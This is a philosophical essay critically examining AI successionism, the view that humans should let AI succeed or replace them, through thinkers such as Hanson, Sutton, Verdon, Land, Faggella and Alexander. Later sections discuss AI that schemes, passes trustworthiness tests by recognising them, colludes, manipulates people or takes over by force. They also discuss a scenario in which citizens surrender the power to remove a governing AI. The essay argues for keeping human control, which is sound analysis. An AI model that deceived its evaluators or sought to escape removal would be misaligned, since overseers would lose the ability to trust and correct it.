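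Finally, Hanson says that AIs are inheriting nearly everything in human culture that they can, such as laughter, love, art, law and democracy. He expects them to pass these on when they help build better AIs. He argues that future AIs can't be rivals because they don't exist yet, so people who fear them are applying an instinct meant for rivals to their own descendants. He calls this "a huge evolutionary mistake".

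He compares this to refusing to let anyone leave Earth because space has so much room that people there would eventually outnumber those who stayed. Once there were two populations, each might reasonably take its own side. But while everyone still lives on Earth, the people who will live in space are simply some of everyone's grandchildren.

### A novel, a virus, an adopted child and a language model

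Hanson accepts some strange consequences of his definition. If someone kicks a pebble and it knocks other pebbles in the same direction, the pebbles are technically that person's descendants, though not valuable ones, because they share hardly any of the person's features and soon stop rolling. He says descendants are most worth indulging when they inherit more from their ancestors, need their support most, do the least harm to other descendants, and seem most likely to reproduce and spread in many circumstances. The table applies these four standards to five cases.

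| | Inherits much? | Needs support? | Harmless to other descendants? | Likely to have a long lineage? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological child | Yes, through genes and upbringing | Yes | Usually | Fairly likely |
| Adopted child | Yes, through upbringing | Yes | Usually | Fairly likely |
| Novel | Some ideas and a style | Yes, from readers | Nearly always | Only if it inspires other writers |
| Computer virus | Very little | No, once released | No | Only if its copies can change |
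| AI trained on human text | Language and knowledge, but perhaps not values | Yes, for now | Unknown | Possibly |

The novel and the virus show that being a descendant, in Hanson's sense, settles very little about how we should treat something. An author may be proud of her novel, but she wouldn't let it starve her children, and a computer virus should be deleted. Whether to indulge the AI depends on the third column. Hanson has a good case for indulging it if it would leave people's children unharmed, but if it would kill them, it fails one of his own standards, however much culture it has inherited.

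Adoption is the best case for Hanson's view. Adoptive parents are real parents even though they pass on no genes, so an AI's lack of DNA can't be enough to exclude it from the family. But adoptive parents usually love a baby long before it has inherited anything from them, including their humor or politics, because they have taken on the care of someone who needs them. If that is what makes people family, absorbing every book ever written might not be enough to make a machine part of ours. A machine that had read nothing might still belong if it could feel lonely and somebody had promised to look after it.

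Domestic animals are perhaps a closer comparison. In a comment under a repost of one of Hanson's essays, a reader quotes the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who says that an animal is domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and that AI is domesticated in this sense because people still decide which systems to develop and release. Sheep have also inherited much from human culture, since farmers bred them for docility and wool, but farmers don't treat their sheep as heirs, even when they care for them with affection.

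### Which lineage someone belongs to

The blog post *Are AIs really our descendants?* (2024) argues that Hanson confuses different kinds of inheritance. A person carries genes, ideas and trillions of bacteria, each with its own line of descent, and what is good for one line may be bad for another. A machine might inherit a person's ideas while wiping out her genes. The post argues that she wouldn't be making an evolutionary mistake if she objected, because she would be defending one lineage in its competition with another.

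A standard formula in biology shows how much this matters. According to Hamilton's rule, natural selection spreads a gene for helping others if

*rb* > *c*,

where *c* is the number of offspring the helper gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is ½. A gene that costs its carrier one child therefore spreads only if it gives her siblings more than two extra children. For a random stranger *r* is 0, and so it is for a machine, which has no DNA. However much the machine gained, a gene for making way for it wouldn't spread.

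Hanson can correctly answer that the rule counts only genes, and that the machine might be a close relative by culture. But then the answer depends on whether one counts genes or culture, and evolutionary theory doesn't tell anyone which to act on. The Shakers, an American religious sect, required celibacy. They gained members by conversion and by taking in orphans, so for a time they had many cultural descendants but no genetic ones. They had dwindled to a handful by the end of the twentieth century, but even if they had flourished, biology alone couldn't show that they were right to give up having children.

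Hanson also says that encoding life in DNA was a temporary choice that couldn't have lasted forever. But nobody chose it, and most things people care about are temporary.

### Children who displace their parents

Parents expect their children to outlive them, but not to displace them. The AIs that worry people would arrive while billions of humans were still alive, and might not depend on any of them.

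One of Hanson's two replies is that such fears are merely an old conflict between generations, sped up. In *2012 Robin Hanson comment on “Intelligence Explosion”*, Hanson (2012) points out that values change faster when technology does, so people now live long enough to see younger, more powerful generations adopt values they dislike. He thinks it matters little whether those younger generations are machines or humans. He calls people who would halt progress until they could fix their descendants' values "value totalitarians".

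One reader replied to his comment that we could also call a nuclear weapon a child of humanity without having to treat it like one. Another notes that human generations have quarrelled over things like which god to worship, but that the young have rarely had both the power and the wish to exterminate the old.

The word "totalitarian" also wrongly implies that an AI can be built neutrally, when every developer gives a system some dispositions, even if only through carelessness. A developer who builds a friendly system instead of a ruthless one hasn't brainwashed the ruthless one, because it never existed. The charge is more plausible when developers retrain a system that already has its own aims, and it would become serious if that system were conscious.

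Hanson's second reply is that the danger is remote. He wrote in 2023 that AIs were at least decades from replacing humans at most tasks, and much further from being able to overpower everyone. He added that developers test and monitor their systems closely and have no reason to expect them to turn murderous suddenly. His forecast about replacing humans at most tasks looks less reliable now than it did then. More importantly, this reply doesn't support the appeal to ancestry, because whether people should fear the machines depends on how dangerous they are, whether or not they are our descendants.

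The analogy with space has the same weakness. Most people would happily let their grandchildren emigrate to Mars, but they would feel differently if they had good evidence that the colonists would come back and kill everyone, and they could object before the colony existed.

### Inheriting the books without the values

A language model can learn what people have written about kindness without becoming kind. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, compares such systems to mirrors in her book *The AI Mirror* (2024). She thinks today's AI reflects human thought without doing any thinking, just as a mirror shows a face without having one. If she is right, it is a mistake to call these systems our children. Her comparison fits a program that completes sentences better than one that carries out long tasks and learns from the results, so it may not fit the machines Hanson has in mind.

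One can also accept the gap between an AI's training text and its values but deny that the gap is unique to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that knowing how a mind was trained helps little in predicting what it will want once its circumstances change. Evolution gave people a taste for energy-rich food, for instance, but they went on to invent sucralose, which is sweet and provides almost no energy. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?*, Hanson (2025) replies that this argument applies equally to human descendants, who will also go on changing under selection and culture. He argues that if nobody can predict what a changed mind will want, people should be just as afraid of their great-great-grandchildren.

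One reader, Falk Lieder, thought the sucralose example was fairly predictable, because an animal that finds sugar with a crude detector will enjoy anything that sets the detector off. Another reader, Erich Grunewald, answered that nobody could have predicted chess, monasteries or philosophy in this way. Both seem right, which suggests that developers can expect their systems to acquire some strange desires without knowing which.

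Hanson's comparison of AIs with our great-great-grandchildren is less reassuring than he intends. If human values would drift until people enjoyed torture, that would be a reason to worry about future humans as well as AIs, and hardly a reason to stop worrying about AIs. There is also some reason to expect humans to drift less far. For the foreseeable future babies will be born hungry, helpless and fond of being held, whereas a machine's makers could leave out these traits without noticing. No culture has yet produced a population indifferent to pain, though Hanson thinks culture makes people nearly as pliable as machines.

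In a conversation that Lantz reproduces in *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers, told Hanson she worried that AIs might just want to make profit. He answered that people already want to make profit. But a baker wants money so that she can buy her son shoes and go dancing. A being that wanted only profit would have inherited her habit of seeking money without her reasons for it.

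### What follows from an evolved habit

Even if Hanson is right about everything so far, and natural selection has tended to spread the habit of indulging all one's descendants, including mechanical ones, it doesn't follow that anyone should indulge them. Natural selection has probably also helped to spread jealousy and the fear of foreigners. A woman who becomes a nun leaves no biological descendants, and people don't normally think her choice is mistaken for that reason.

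David Hume noticed in 1740 that writers on morality often begin with claims about what is the case and then, without explanation, start telling people what they ought to do. Moving from the first to the second requires a further claim about what matters. "This bridge is about to collapse" is a reason to stay off it because people want to live. Hanson needs a similar claim, such as that people ought to promote their own influence on the distant future, but many people care very little about such influence.

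He anticipates the objection and replies that few moral theorists would give priority to raw fear of whatever is different. He uses evolution partly to explain away the fear of AI. If people are afraid only because an ancient instinct has misfired, their fear is poor evidence of danger. This is a better argument, but it applies equally to people who feel tenderly towards a machine because someone has called it a child. They may also be misapplying a feeling that evolved for babies.

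### Sutton and the ages of the universe

Richard Sutton relies less on family feeling, though he uses its language too. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI is a major transition for the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets can give rise to life. Sutton calls everything alive so far a replicator, meaning that it can copy itself without understanding how the copies work. Parents, for example, can produce an intelligent child without understanding intelligence. Sutton says people are now beginning to design intelligent things that will design others, and he thinks humanity should be proud of starting this age of design.

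It isn't clear that AI has entered the age of design yet. Developers train today's leading models on enormous amounts of data and then struggle to explain what the models have learned, so they are in some ways more like parents than engineers. In *The future of AI*, Sutton himself expects future systems to keep learning from their own experience, which would make them even less like something a designer had planned.

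The same talk abstract contains the clearest example of Hume's complaint. Sutton suggests that the universe is bound to produce AI as its next major stage, and concludes that people should welcome it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". He leaves out the premise that people should embrace whatever the universe does next. In several billion years the Sun will swell up and make the Earth uninhabitable. That is also a step in the universe's development, but hardly anyone thinks people should welcome it.

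Sutton would presumably reply that a dying Sun isn't progress. But the sequence from dust to stars to life to design counts as progress only if one already values the later stages more than the earlier ones. Most people do value life more than dust, because living things can be happy, or beautiful, or know something. If those are the reasons, the value of the machines depends on whether they will have these qualities, which can't be inferred from their place in the sequence.

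Patel objected that future humans could turn out to be Nazis, and that people wouldn't want to hand power to them just for being human. Sutton answered that most people have little influence over governments or atom bombs anyway. He added that people who think the world is in a good state will fear change, whereas he thinks it is in a pretty bad one. Patel pointed out that Russians under the tsar had good reason to want change, but would still have been wise to ask what sort of change the Bolsheviks were offering.

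Sutton then agreed that people should try to make the future good. He warned against the entitlement of thinking that those who were here first should always get their way, and suggested that change should be voluntary. These are sensible answers, but they are in tension with his larger claim, because if change should be voluntary, people may refuse it, and it matters a great deal whether anyone has asked them.

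His view of how to treat AIs also falls short of supporting succession. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his argument that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as mere slaves, and that people might in some contexts regard them as citizens, though he made an exception for systems such as self-driving cars. Citizens have to live under the same laws as everyone else, and accepting new citizens doesn't usually require the existing ones to leave.

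### Verdon's physics and Land's apocalypse

In 2022, Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who posts as Based Beff Jezos, founded effective accelerationism, or e/acc, whose followers want to develop AI as fast as possible. Verdon borrows a hypothesis from another physicist, Jeremy England, who suggested that when energy flows through matter for long enough, the matter tends to arrange itself so as to absorb and dissipate more of it. Verdon sees living things as examples of this. He thinks that intelligent creatures and market economies are better at finding and using energy than simpler life, and that AI could be better still. In his view, then, building AI would further a natural tendency of the universe. Vox quotes him as writing that e/acc "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

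England's hypothesis is uncertain, though simulations of simple systems give it some support. The laws of thermodynamics permit life and intelligence but don't guarantee them. The Moon, for example, has had sunlight for more than four billion years without developing life.

Even if the hypothesis is true, using a lot of energy isn't an achievement in itself. The Sun gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, and a resting 70-kilogram person gives off about 1.4, roughly 7,000 times as much. But a full electric kettle weighing 2.7 kilograms uses about 3,000 watts, or more than 1,000 watts per kilogram, so it scores hundreds of times higher than a person by this measure.

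Verdon would object that he cares about civilisations that keep growing, not about appliances. That standard is much more sensible, but it is different from judging by energy use. A growing civilisation may be good because of the lives people lead in it. If so, its energy use is only a rough sign of its value, since a vast network of factories with nobody conscious in it could use just as much.

Several powerful people have been friendly to e/acc. The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Sam Altman told Verdon online that Verdon couldn't "outaccelerate" him. This doesn't show that either man accepts the end of humanity. Many people who like the slogan probably want cheaper energy and fewer regulations.

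The British philosopher Nick Land developed an earlier, less comforting version of accelerationism in the 1990s. Science and Culture quotes the philosopher Vincent Lê, who says Land regards capitalism as a process that will create an artificial superintelligence and wipe out the human species. Land wrote that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future", and the thought gives him joy. White supremacists have also taken up the word "accelerationism", but Lê points out that Land has no interest in preserving human populations of any kind.

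Land doesn't claim that succession would be good for anybody. He thinks that people are narcissists who imagine that reality revolves around them, and he leaps from the claim that none of their values will survive to the conclusion that all they can do for the inhuman future is get out of its way. But if human values count for nothing because they won't last, there is nothing wrong with standing in the way either. Land's joy and his admiration for a truth that leaves human wishes out are also feelings that some humans happen to have.

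### Value to whom

Sigal Samuel's main objection in Vox is that successionists talk about more valuable species without saying who would value them. She writes that value doesn't come from a cosmic position because it is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". Williams had made much the same point against people who think the universe has a ranking of value. The objection is strong against Sutton's appeal to the universe's point of view, but weaker against the claim that conscious machines would be valuable to themselves, since Samuel's principle would apply to them too.

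She also thinks that successionism is a religion in disguise. Verdon's own words give this some support, since he calls e/acc a "meta-religion" and talks of having faith in the universe's drive towards intelligence. In a conversation with the podcaster Sean Illing, Samuel discussed how the movement borrows older ideas of salvation and transcendence. A belief isn't false just because it resembles a religious one, and many people who campaign against cruelty got their principles from a church. But if people need faith to derive a duty from thermodynamics, thermodynamics alone doesn't establish that duty.

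Neither Samuel nor Vallor wants to defend humans exactly as they are. Samuel notes that farming changed the human jaw, and quotes Vallor, who calls the usual defence, that human value lies in certain fixed traits, "the naive version of humanism". This makes their position harder to attack with the successionist argument that species always change. Samuel agrees that they do, but denies that people must therefore accept every change that somebody proposes.

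### If nobody could have prevented it

Sutton argues in four steps that AI, or humans augmented by AI, will inevitably succeed present-day humans. First, no government or organisation can decide for everyone how the world should be run. Second, researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works. Third, they won't stop at human-level intelligence. Fourth, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time.

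Patel accepted all this, but the first and last steps are open to doubt. Countries can sometimes agree without a world government. Under a 1987 treaty, nearly all of them stopped making the refrigerants that were destroying the ozone layer. AI is far more profitable than refrigerants, and competition between developers makes restraint harder, but neither fact shows that restraint is impossible.

One objection to the last step is that the cleverest people in a country seldom run it. Sutton could answer that a superintelligence would be ahead of everyone by a much larger margin, and he may well be right. His conclusion also has no date, and it covers two very different outcomes, since a woman with an implant that improves her memory and a machine that had killed her might both count as successors.

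If succession were strictly inevitable, so that it would happen at the same time and in the same way whatever anyone did, the surrender argument would fail, because people can surrender only what they could have kept. Sutton's pride would also be unjustified. People might be glad of succession, as they might be glad of a sunrise, but the builders of AI would deserve neither credit nor blame for something nobody could have changed. People could still face succession bravely, as they can face certain death.

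Sutton says the one choice people have is whether to think of AIs as offspring to be proud of or as strangers to be horrified by. Perhaps they can choose this, but thinking of AIs as offspring doesn't make them our offspring.

An outcome can also be inevitable in a looser sense, where somebody will almost certainly bring it about but no particular person has to. On a hot public holiday, somebody will almost certainly drop litter in the park, but each person who does so could have found a bin and deserves some blame. Similarly, it may be certain that some company will build a dangerous machine, but no particular engineer has to work there. This kind of inevitability excuses hardly anyone, and people who refuse can still earn credit even if their refusal doesn't change the result. It also doesn't mean that succession might as well come soon, just as doctors are right to delay death even though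 everyone dies eventually.

Truthdig quotes Sutton as saying that AIs may "displace us from existence" and that people shouldn't resist. This advice makes sense only if resistance might achieve something.

### The same mistake in the Darwinian verdict

On the Darwinian reading, "deserves extinction" is only a prediction that a species which makes itself replaceable will die out. Anyone who adds that it should die out makes the same unsupported inference as Sutton, although Sutton also tells those being displaced to be proud. Both observe or expect that one kind of thing will displace another and conclude that it ought to.

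The word "adaptive" makes the leap easy to miss. In the conversation that Lantz reproduces, Hanson's most confident prediction is that humanity's descendants will be adaptive to their circumstances. Faggella has also interviewed him under the title *A Successor Must be Adaptive*. In biology, a trait is adaptive if it helps a creature leave descendants in its environment. The word sounds like praise, but it also applies to the traits that help a tapeworm reproduce inside its host.

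The dodo's ancestors lost the ability to fly on an island without predators. This left the dodo badly adapted to the rats that sailors later brought, but it didn't give the rats a right to the island.

A defender of the surrender argument has a particular reason to avoid this reading. If defeat showed that humans deserved to lose, it would also show that the machines deserved to win, a conclusion Land would welcome. One reader of *The Memetics of AI Successionism* suggested "AI Might doesn't make AI Right" as a slogan against succession. Anyone who agrees can't also say that defeat would prove humanity's guilt. Anyone who wants to blame people for giving in needs a standard by which the losing side could have been right.

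## Conditions under which a handover might be acceptable

Many people would refuse a handover to today's machines but not to every possible future machine. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Alignment and Succession* grants that many versions of successionism are obviously bad and wants people to think very carefully before making irreversible changes, but considers it illegitimate to rule out every form of succession now. Anyone who takes this middle position has to explain which machines would qualify and how people could tell.

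Some would allow a successor only as a last resort. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that humans collectively have absolute value and should be preserved. But if climate change or an incurable virus brought the species to the brink, they think it might be useful to plan for a successor that could hand that value down. Similarly, *why i am not a successionist* rejects choosing an AI because it is "better", but supports trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction were nearly inevitable. This is consistent with the surrender argument, which condemns only giving up without necessity. However, it is hard to decide when the emergency has begun. People who already want to build a successor have a motive to declare an emergency early, and what they build might cause one.

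### Faggella's criteria

In *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI*, a Future of Life Institute podcast interview from May 2024, Daniel Faggella explained why he wants a worthy successor. He borrows Spinoza's idea that every living thing strives to persist, and calls whatever it can use to do so its "potentia". Examples include hard shells, sight, flight and speech. None of these existed when life began, and he thinks most potentia has yet to appear.

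His reasons imply that a worthy successor must be conscious, because he hopes for minds whose experience is far more blissful than a human's. They also imply that it must keep developing new powers, and with them new kinds of good. Vox reports that at his symposium he called the capacity for experience and moral value a flame, and suggested that humanity may not be the best torch to carry it.

Faggella's first argument is that greater potentia makes greater goods possible. A sea snail can't fall in love or do anything for its community, so a being as far beyond humans as humans are beyond sea snails might discover goods that nobody can imagine yet. That may be true, but greater power also makes new evils possible, such as torture, which sea snails aren't capable of either. The second criterion is therefore worth little unless the successor also cares whether it brings about goods or evils.

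Faggella's other argument is about survival. Humans might be able to deflect a small asteroid, but he thinks something worse will eventually come along, perhaps a hostile species from elsewhere in the galaxy, and life will need a stronger defender. This is a good reason to want powerful machines, but they could protect life without taking over from humans. The argument supports a successor only if humans couldn't survive even with the machines' help.

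When the interviewer asked whether his view meant racing to build superintelligence immediately, he answered, "Not at all." He also thinks that most people's opinions on the subject, including his own, come more from temperament and upbringing than from reasoning. This admission is unusually candid, but it is in some tension with his claim that there is a strong moral mandate to create posthuman intelligence eventually.

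### Alexander's conditions

In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander imagines two futures. In the optimistic one, AIs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, remember humans fondly, and make art that means as little to humans as *Ulysses* would to a caveman, while humans stay on Earth or die out. In the pessimistic one, an unconscious machine turns everyone and everything into paperclips. Alexander expects something in between, and he gives conditions that would make it more like the optimistic future.

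One proposed condition is that the successors be conscious, because if consciousness ended permanently, everything that matters might be lost. With luck, anything clever enough to outcompete people will also be conscious. But consciousness might occur in only a few kinds of information processing. In humans it seems closely linked to brain waves, and existing AIs have nothing like them.

Alexander would also be more willing to accept successors who were clearly distinct individuals. Millions of copies of a chatbot can run at once, but a society of them might be more like a hive mind than a nation. He says little about why this matters. One reason might be that friendship takes at least two people. Another is that in a society of separate individuals, somebody can object when the others are about to do something terrible.

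His next condition is that the machines should care about art, science, philosophy and finding things out. Any machine with a goal needs some science, since even making paperclips requires physics. Machines may be less likely to care about music, which may be an accidental by-product of the human brain. If people make art largely to impress one another, a machine with nobody to impress might never make any. This condition makes more sense for a civilisation than for each of its members. Someone who is bored by music and philosophy has as much right to live as anyone, but a galaxy in which nobody ever enjoyed either would have lost a great deal.

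Even if the AIs met all these conditions, Alexander would object to their replacing humans by force. Like Williams, he imagines hostile aliens on their way to Earth. The aliens are probably conscious individuals with hopes of their own, but he bets even Larry Page would want humans to fight back. Alexander doesn't think this is prejudice, any more than it was racist of Native Americans not to want English colonists to wipe them out. People have rights to life, liberty and property, so he would be most willing to accept replacement by an AI that didn't want to replace anyone by force.

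This condition concerns what the successor does to people now alive, while the others concern what the successor is like. It should cover trickery as well as force. A machine that could talk nearly anyone into nearly anything would not need force, and a population it had talked into dying out would hardly have consented.

### Why Yudkowsky and Soares would wait

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares share more of the successionists' hopes than their reputation suggests. On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they write that humanity should build superintelligence someday, and that a civilisation locked forever into the values of twenty-first-century humans would be dystopian. They would like the future to be full of strange minds with values unlike their own. But they expect any superintelligence that developers rush to build now to kill everyone and leave nothing of value in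 humanity's place.

They give several reasons. A superintelligence might not be conscious. Even a conscious one probably wouldn't want to fill the universe with other conscious beings who were doing well. Most possible minds don't share their taste for variety, so the first superintelligence would probably take all the resources within reach and prevent any other civilisation from arising. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, the idea that a tolerant society can't let intolerant people take it over. They wouldn't mind if a few intolerant minds existed one day, as long as somebody could stop them from killing their neighbours.

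Soares illustrates the danger with a parable in which some engineers reassure each other that their AI won't have simple goals like a paperclip-maker's. The AI then burns the Earth for fuel and covers galaxies with elaborate puppet shows, no two of them alike, with no conscious being left to watch. The parable counts against relying on Faggella's second criterion alone, because this machine never stops producing something new.

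Yudkowsky and Soares's weakest reason is the one about most possible minds, because developers don't choose a mind at random from all the possible ones. The risk depends on how much control developers have over the minds they produce, and experts disagree about that. But Yudkowsky and Soares don't need certainty to recommend waiting. Waiting unnecessarily would mean losing whatever good the machines would have done in the meantime, including the cures that Barnett hopes for, but if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, going ahead would mean losing everything with no chance to try again.

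### Six tests for handing over decisions

Machines could also take over decisions without humans dying out. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* that people should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions, because AIs could be more virtuous than people, much cleverer, and quick enough to cope with very rapid change. The blogger thinks these AIs should reflect carefully on ethics and be willing to change their minds, because almost every past society oppressed somebody, and it would be suspicious if ours were the first to make no terrible mistakes.

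The AIs would first have to pass six tests. There should be strong evidence that they aren't secretly scheming, either from how they behave when they could get away with misbehaving or from research that reveals their motives. They should be better at philosophy than the best humans, as judged by professional philosophers. They should be willing to revise their values, but their preferences should otherwise be stable, unlike those of current systems. They should be intelligent enough for whatever decisions people give them. And they should already have done well at something with lower stakes, such as running a company.

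The test of philosophical ability is the hardest to apply. Bentham's Bulldog expects the right moral view to seem so bizarre that people today would ignore it if they heard it. If so, a panel of philosophers might be unable to tell a great moral discovery from an eloquent mistake. A beginner can tell that a chess engine is good because it wins, but ethics has no comparable measure of success. Mistakes could also be extremely serious. A world that is perfect according to one theory of population ethics might have about 1 percent of its possible value according to another. Bentham's Bulldog uses this to show how much humans could lose by getting ethics wrong, but an AI with the wrong theory would lose just as much.

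### What people could check beforehand

The table takes the main conditions from all these lists and asks how people would know that a machine met them.

| Condition | Can people check it beforehand? | Who could judge? | Could they undo a mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Not reliably, with present methods | Experts, who disagree | Perhaps not, since nobody might notice |
| Distinct individuals | Partly, by seeing whether copies disagree and act separately | Researchers from outside the company | Perhaps, while people can still alter the systems |
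| Art, curiosity and new kinds of good | Partly, though imitation can look the same | Audiences and critics | Only if somebody survives who misses them |
| Competence | Yes, starting with small tasks | Whoever has to live with the results | Usually, if the task is small |
| Good moral judgement | Only where people already know the answer | Philosophers and the public, who disagree | Only if people can still remove the machine |
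| No force or trickery | Only in situations where the machine could be caught | Independent inspectors | Probably not |

Competence is by far the easiest condition to check, and the one developers have the most commercial reason to meet. So a machine might well meet it years before anyone knew whether it met the others.

Developers shouldn't be the ones to judge. Faggella thinks that people's views on AI tend to follow their incentives. Those behind in the race want as few rules as possible, for example, while those in front are happier to talk to regulators. A company that had spent billions on a candidate successor would be reluctant to report that it wasn't conscious.

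Bentham's Bulldog suggests handing control to the leading AIs of several companies, and only if they agree on a plan, so that no one company can seize power. Investigators would check that the AIs weren't colluding. This arrangement would help if one company had secretly built its AI to serve its owners, but it would help less if all the AIs had learned the same mistake from similar training, because they could agree and still be wrong.

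### An AI that passes every test

Suppose an AI meets every condition on these lists, as far as anyone can tell. It has run a company, then a city, and has governed a country well for twenty years. Philosophers admire its arguments and audiences love its music. Citizens can still vote to remove it, and engineers can carry out the result. The government now proposes to abolish both the vote and the means of enforcing it.

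Tests of whether a machine is trustworthy become less informative as machines become more capable, because an untrustworthy machine becomes more likely to pass. For example, people might begin by thinking there is an even chance that a machine is trustworthy, and a trustworthy machine always passes. If an untrustworthy one would pass one time in five, a pass raises the probability that this machine is trustworthy to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent. If an untrustworthy one would pass one time in three, a pass raises it only to 75 percent. An untrustworthy machine that could recognise a test and work out what the examiners hoped to see would pass almost every time, so the examiners would learn almost nothing from a pass.

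Now suppose that permanent rule by a trustworthy machine is worth 100, but only 90 if people keep the power to remove it, because they will sometimes use that power foolishly. Rule by an untrustworthy machine is worth 0 if they can't remove it and 50 if they can. If *p* is the probability that it is trustworthy, giving up the power is better when

100*p* > 90*p* + 50(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above five-sixths, or about 83 percent. The easier tests leave the citizens short of that, and the harder ones leave them exactly undecided. If an untrustworthy machine that nobody could remove would kill everyone, an outcome worth, say, −1,000, *p* would have to be above 99 percent.

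The citizens also have a reason that doesn't depend on these numbers. The machine earned its whole record while they could remove it, so the record doesn't show how it would behave once they couldn't. The power to remove it may be part of why those twenty years went so well. Even an untrustworthy machine would do them little harm if it governed well for as long as they could remove it.

Bentham's Bulldog objects to leaving humans in charge with machines as advisers, because giving a beginner a veto over the moves of Magnus Carlsen, the former world chess champion, would only make him play worse. That is a good argument against letting people overrule the machine on each decision, but it is less convincing against letting them dismiss it. Most voters couldn't run a hospital, but they can tell when hospitals have got worse and vote out the government responsible.

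People might also dismiss the machine for giving correct advice. If it told them to spend a tenth of their income on relieving the suffering of wild animals, they might well dismiss it, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks the most important moral advice is the kind that people would reject. This is a real drawback of letting people dismiss the machine, though rules such as requiring two votes a year apart could reduce it. Bentham's Bulldog also says that an early handover should ideally be reversible through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention.

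A legal process is useless if nobody can carry out its decisions. Twenty years after a handover, few citizens might remember how to run a court or a water supply. They would need to keep practising, perhaps by governing one province themselves, just as airline pilots practise landing by hand although the autopilot can do it.

Bentham's Bulldog also replies that leaving power with humans can itself be irreversible, because they have sometimes locked in terrible institutions for centuries. That is true, and it is a reason to prevent permanent human tyranny as well. But citizens can't take back the power to remove the machine once they give it up, and if they keep it now, they can still give it up next year. It is hard to see what test result would justify giving up that power unless keeping it was very dangerous, for example because a would-be dictator was about to seize the controls.

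If the machine might be conscious, removing it from office shouldn't mean deleting it. Politicians who lose elections go home.

### Keeping AI as a tool

People could try to avoid this choice by never letting AI become more than a tool, which was Brad Carson's position at the symposium. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed a more ambitious version on Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory. He thinks of the worthy successor as a wiser civilisation, and of AI as a set of tools that might help people become one by making them clearer thinkers and better philosophers.

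A strict defender of the surrender argument would still object if the tool were powerful enough to replace humans, because everyone else would be at its owner's mercy. A defender of the narrower version, who objects only to irrevocable dependence, would accept such a tool as long as people could switch it off, manage without it, and exert some control over its owners.

If a machine used as a tool is a moral patient, people who use it day and night without asking may be wronging it, perhaps gravely. *Superhuman Moral Standing* describes several views of what gives a being moral standing, and on some of them a future machine could have more of it than a human. If moral standing depends on pleasure and pain, a machine capable of vastly more happiness than a person might deserve much more weight. The same might be true of a vastly more rational machine if standing depends on the ability to reason.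 If it depends on the capacity to flourish in activities such as close friendship, a brilliant research program with no friends might have little standing. Its owners could therefore be mistreating it on one view but not on another.

Developers might make the machine enjoy its work, but this doesn't clearly solve the problem. If parents could raise a child to want nothing except to clean other people's houses, most people would think they had wronged her, however cheerfully she cleaned. A better answer is to build only tools that almost certainly aren't moral patients. But companies want machines that remember, plan and pursue goals for weeks, and the moral status of those machines is the hardest to judge. Carson's option may therefore require people to give up some of the most useful tools.

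The New Atlantis' *Will AI Be Alive?* argues that robots with general intelligence would be alive in a partial but real sense, and that people should act as their stewards rather than as their masters or slaves. Stewardship suits a machine that needs looking after, but it is harder to defend for one that is wiser than its steward, since guardians normally have to give up control when their wards grow up.

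### Coexistence with guaranteed human standing

Humans could instead give machines rights and keep guaranteed rights of their own. This answers the complaint about tools, but it makes the relative size of the two populations important. If 8 billion humans shared a democracy with 72 billion digital minds, with one vote each, humans would have a tenth of the votes. A digital mind might also copy itself a thousand times the week before an election. Bentham's Bulldog welcomes the prospect of digital minds eventually making nearly all decisions, as a further step in the liberal tradition of extending rights. He notes that preventing it would require denying most of the population a vote.

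A guarantee would therefore have to give humans something the majority couldn't vote away. Bentham's Bulldog suggests that they could keep full control of the solar system, while AIs decided what to do with the rest of the universe. Most people have no plans for distant galaxies, so they would give up little they wanted.

But a guarantee from a much stronger party may not protect the weaker one. In 1868 the United States promised the Black Hills to the Lakota by treaty, and in 1877, after prospectors had found gold there, it took the land. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that the Lakota were owed compensation, but they refused the money because they wanted the land. A species that controlled one solar system in a galaxy run by machines would be in a similar position if the machines found a use for its star.

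A defender of the surrender argument would therefore probably call this surrender, unless something other than goodwill upheld the guarantee. The machines might uphold it because they need the same rules among themselves. If thousands of independent AIs relied on treaties with one another, each might be reluctant to let any of them break one. This is a practical reason to want Alexander's distinct individuals, since a hive mind would have no other AIs to hold it to the guarantee.

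### Changing humans gradually

A third way is for humans to change until the difference between them and their successors no longer matters much. *why i am not a successionist* would accept a future that belonged to humanity's actual descendants, even very different ones, because humans came from apes in the same way. It contrasts this with a hypothetical case in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps, and take over the planet.

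People who object that a handover would end humanity have to say what humanity is. Samuel and Vallor don't think it is a set of fixed traits, so they can't simply forbid change. Samuel thinks this is a problem for Pope Leo's call to "remain profoundly human", which she takes to mean using technology to cure disease but not to augment the species. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), an interview with Samuel, Vallor is strongly pro-human but not against technology, and admits that humanists have wrongly denied feelings and intelligence to other living things. But she thinks that wanting to leave humanity behind is often a symptom of loneliness and failing institutions rather than enlightenment. If she is right, people should be wary of making permanent changes to themselves while they feel that way.

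Individual enhancement does fairly well on the questions in the table. A volunteer can try a memory implant and judge whether her life is better, and if it isn't, a surgeon may be able to remove it. Changes to genes that children inherit are different, because the people who live with them had no say, and a mistake may spread before anyone notices.

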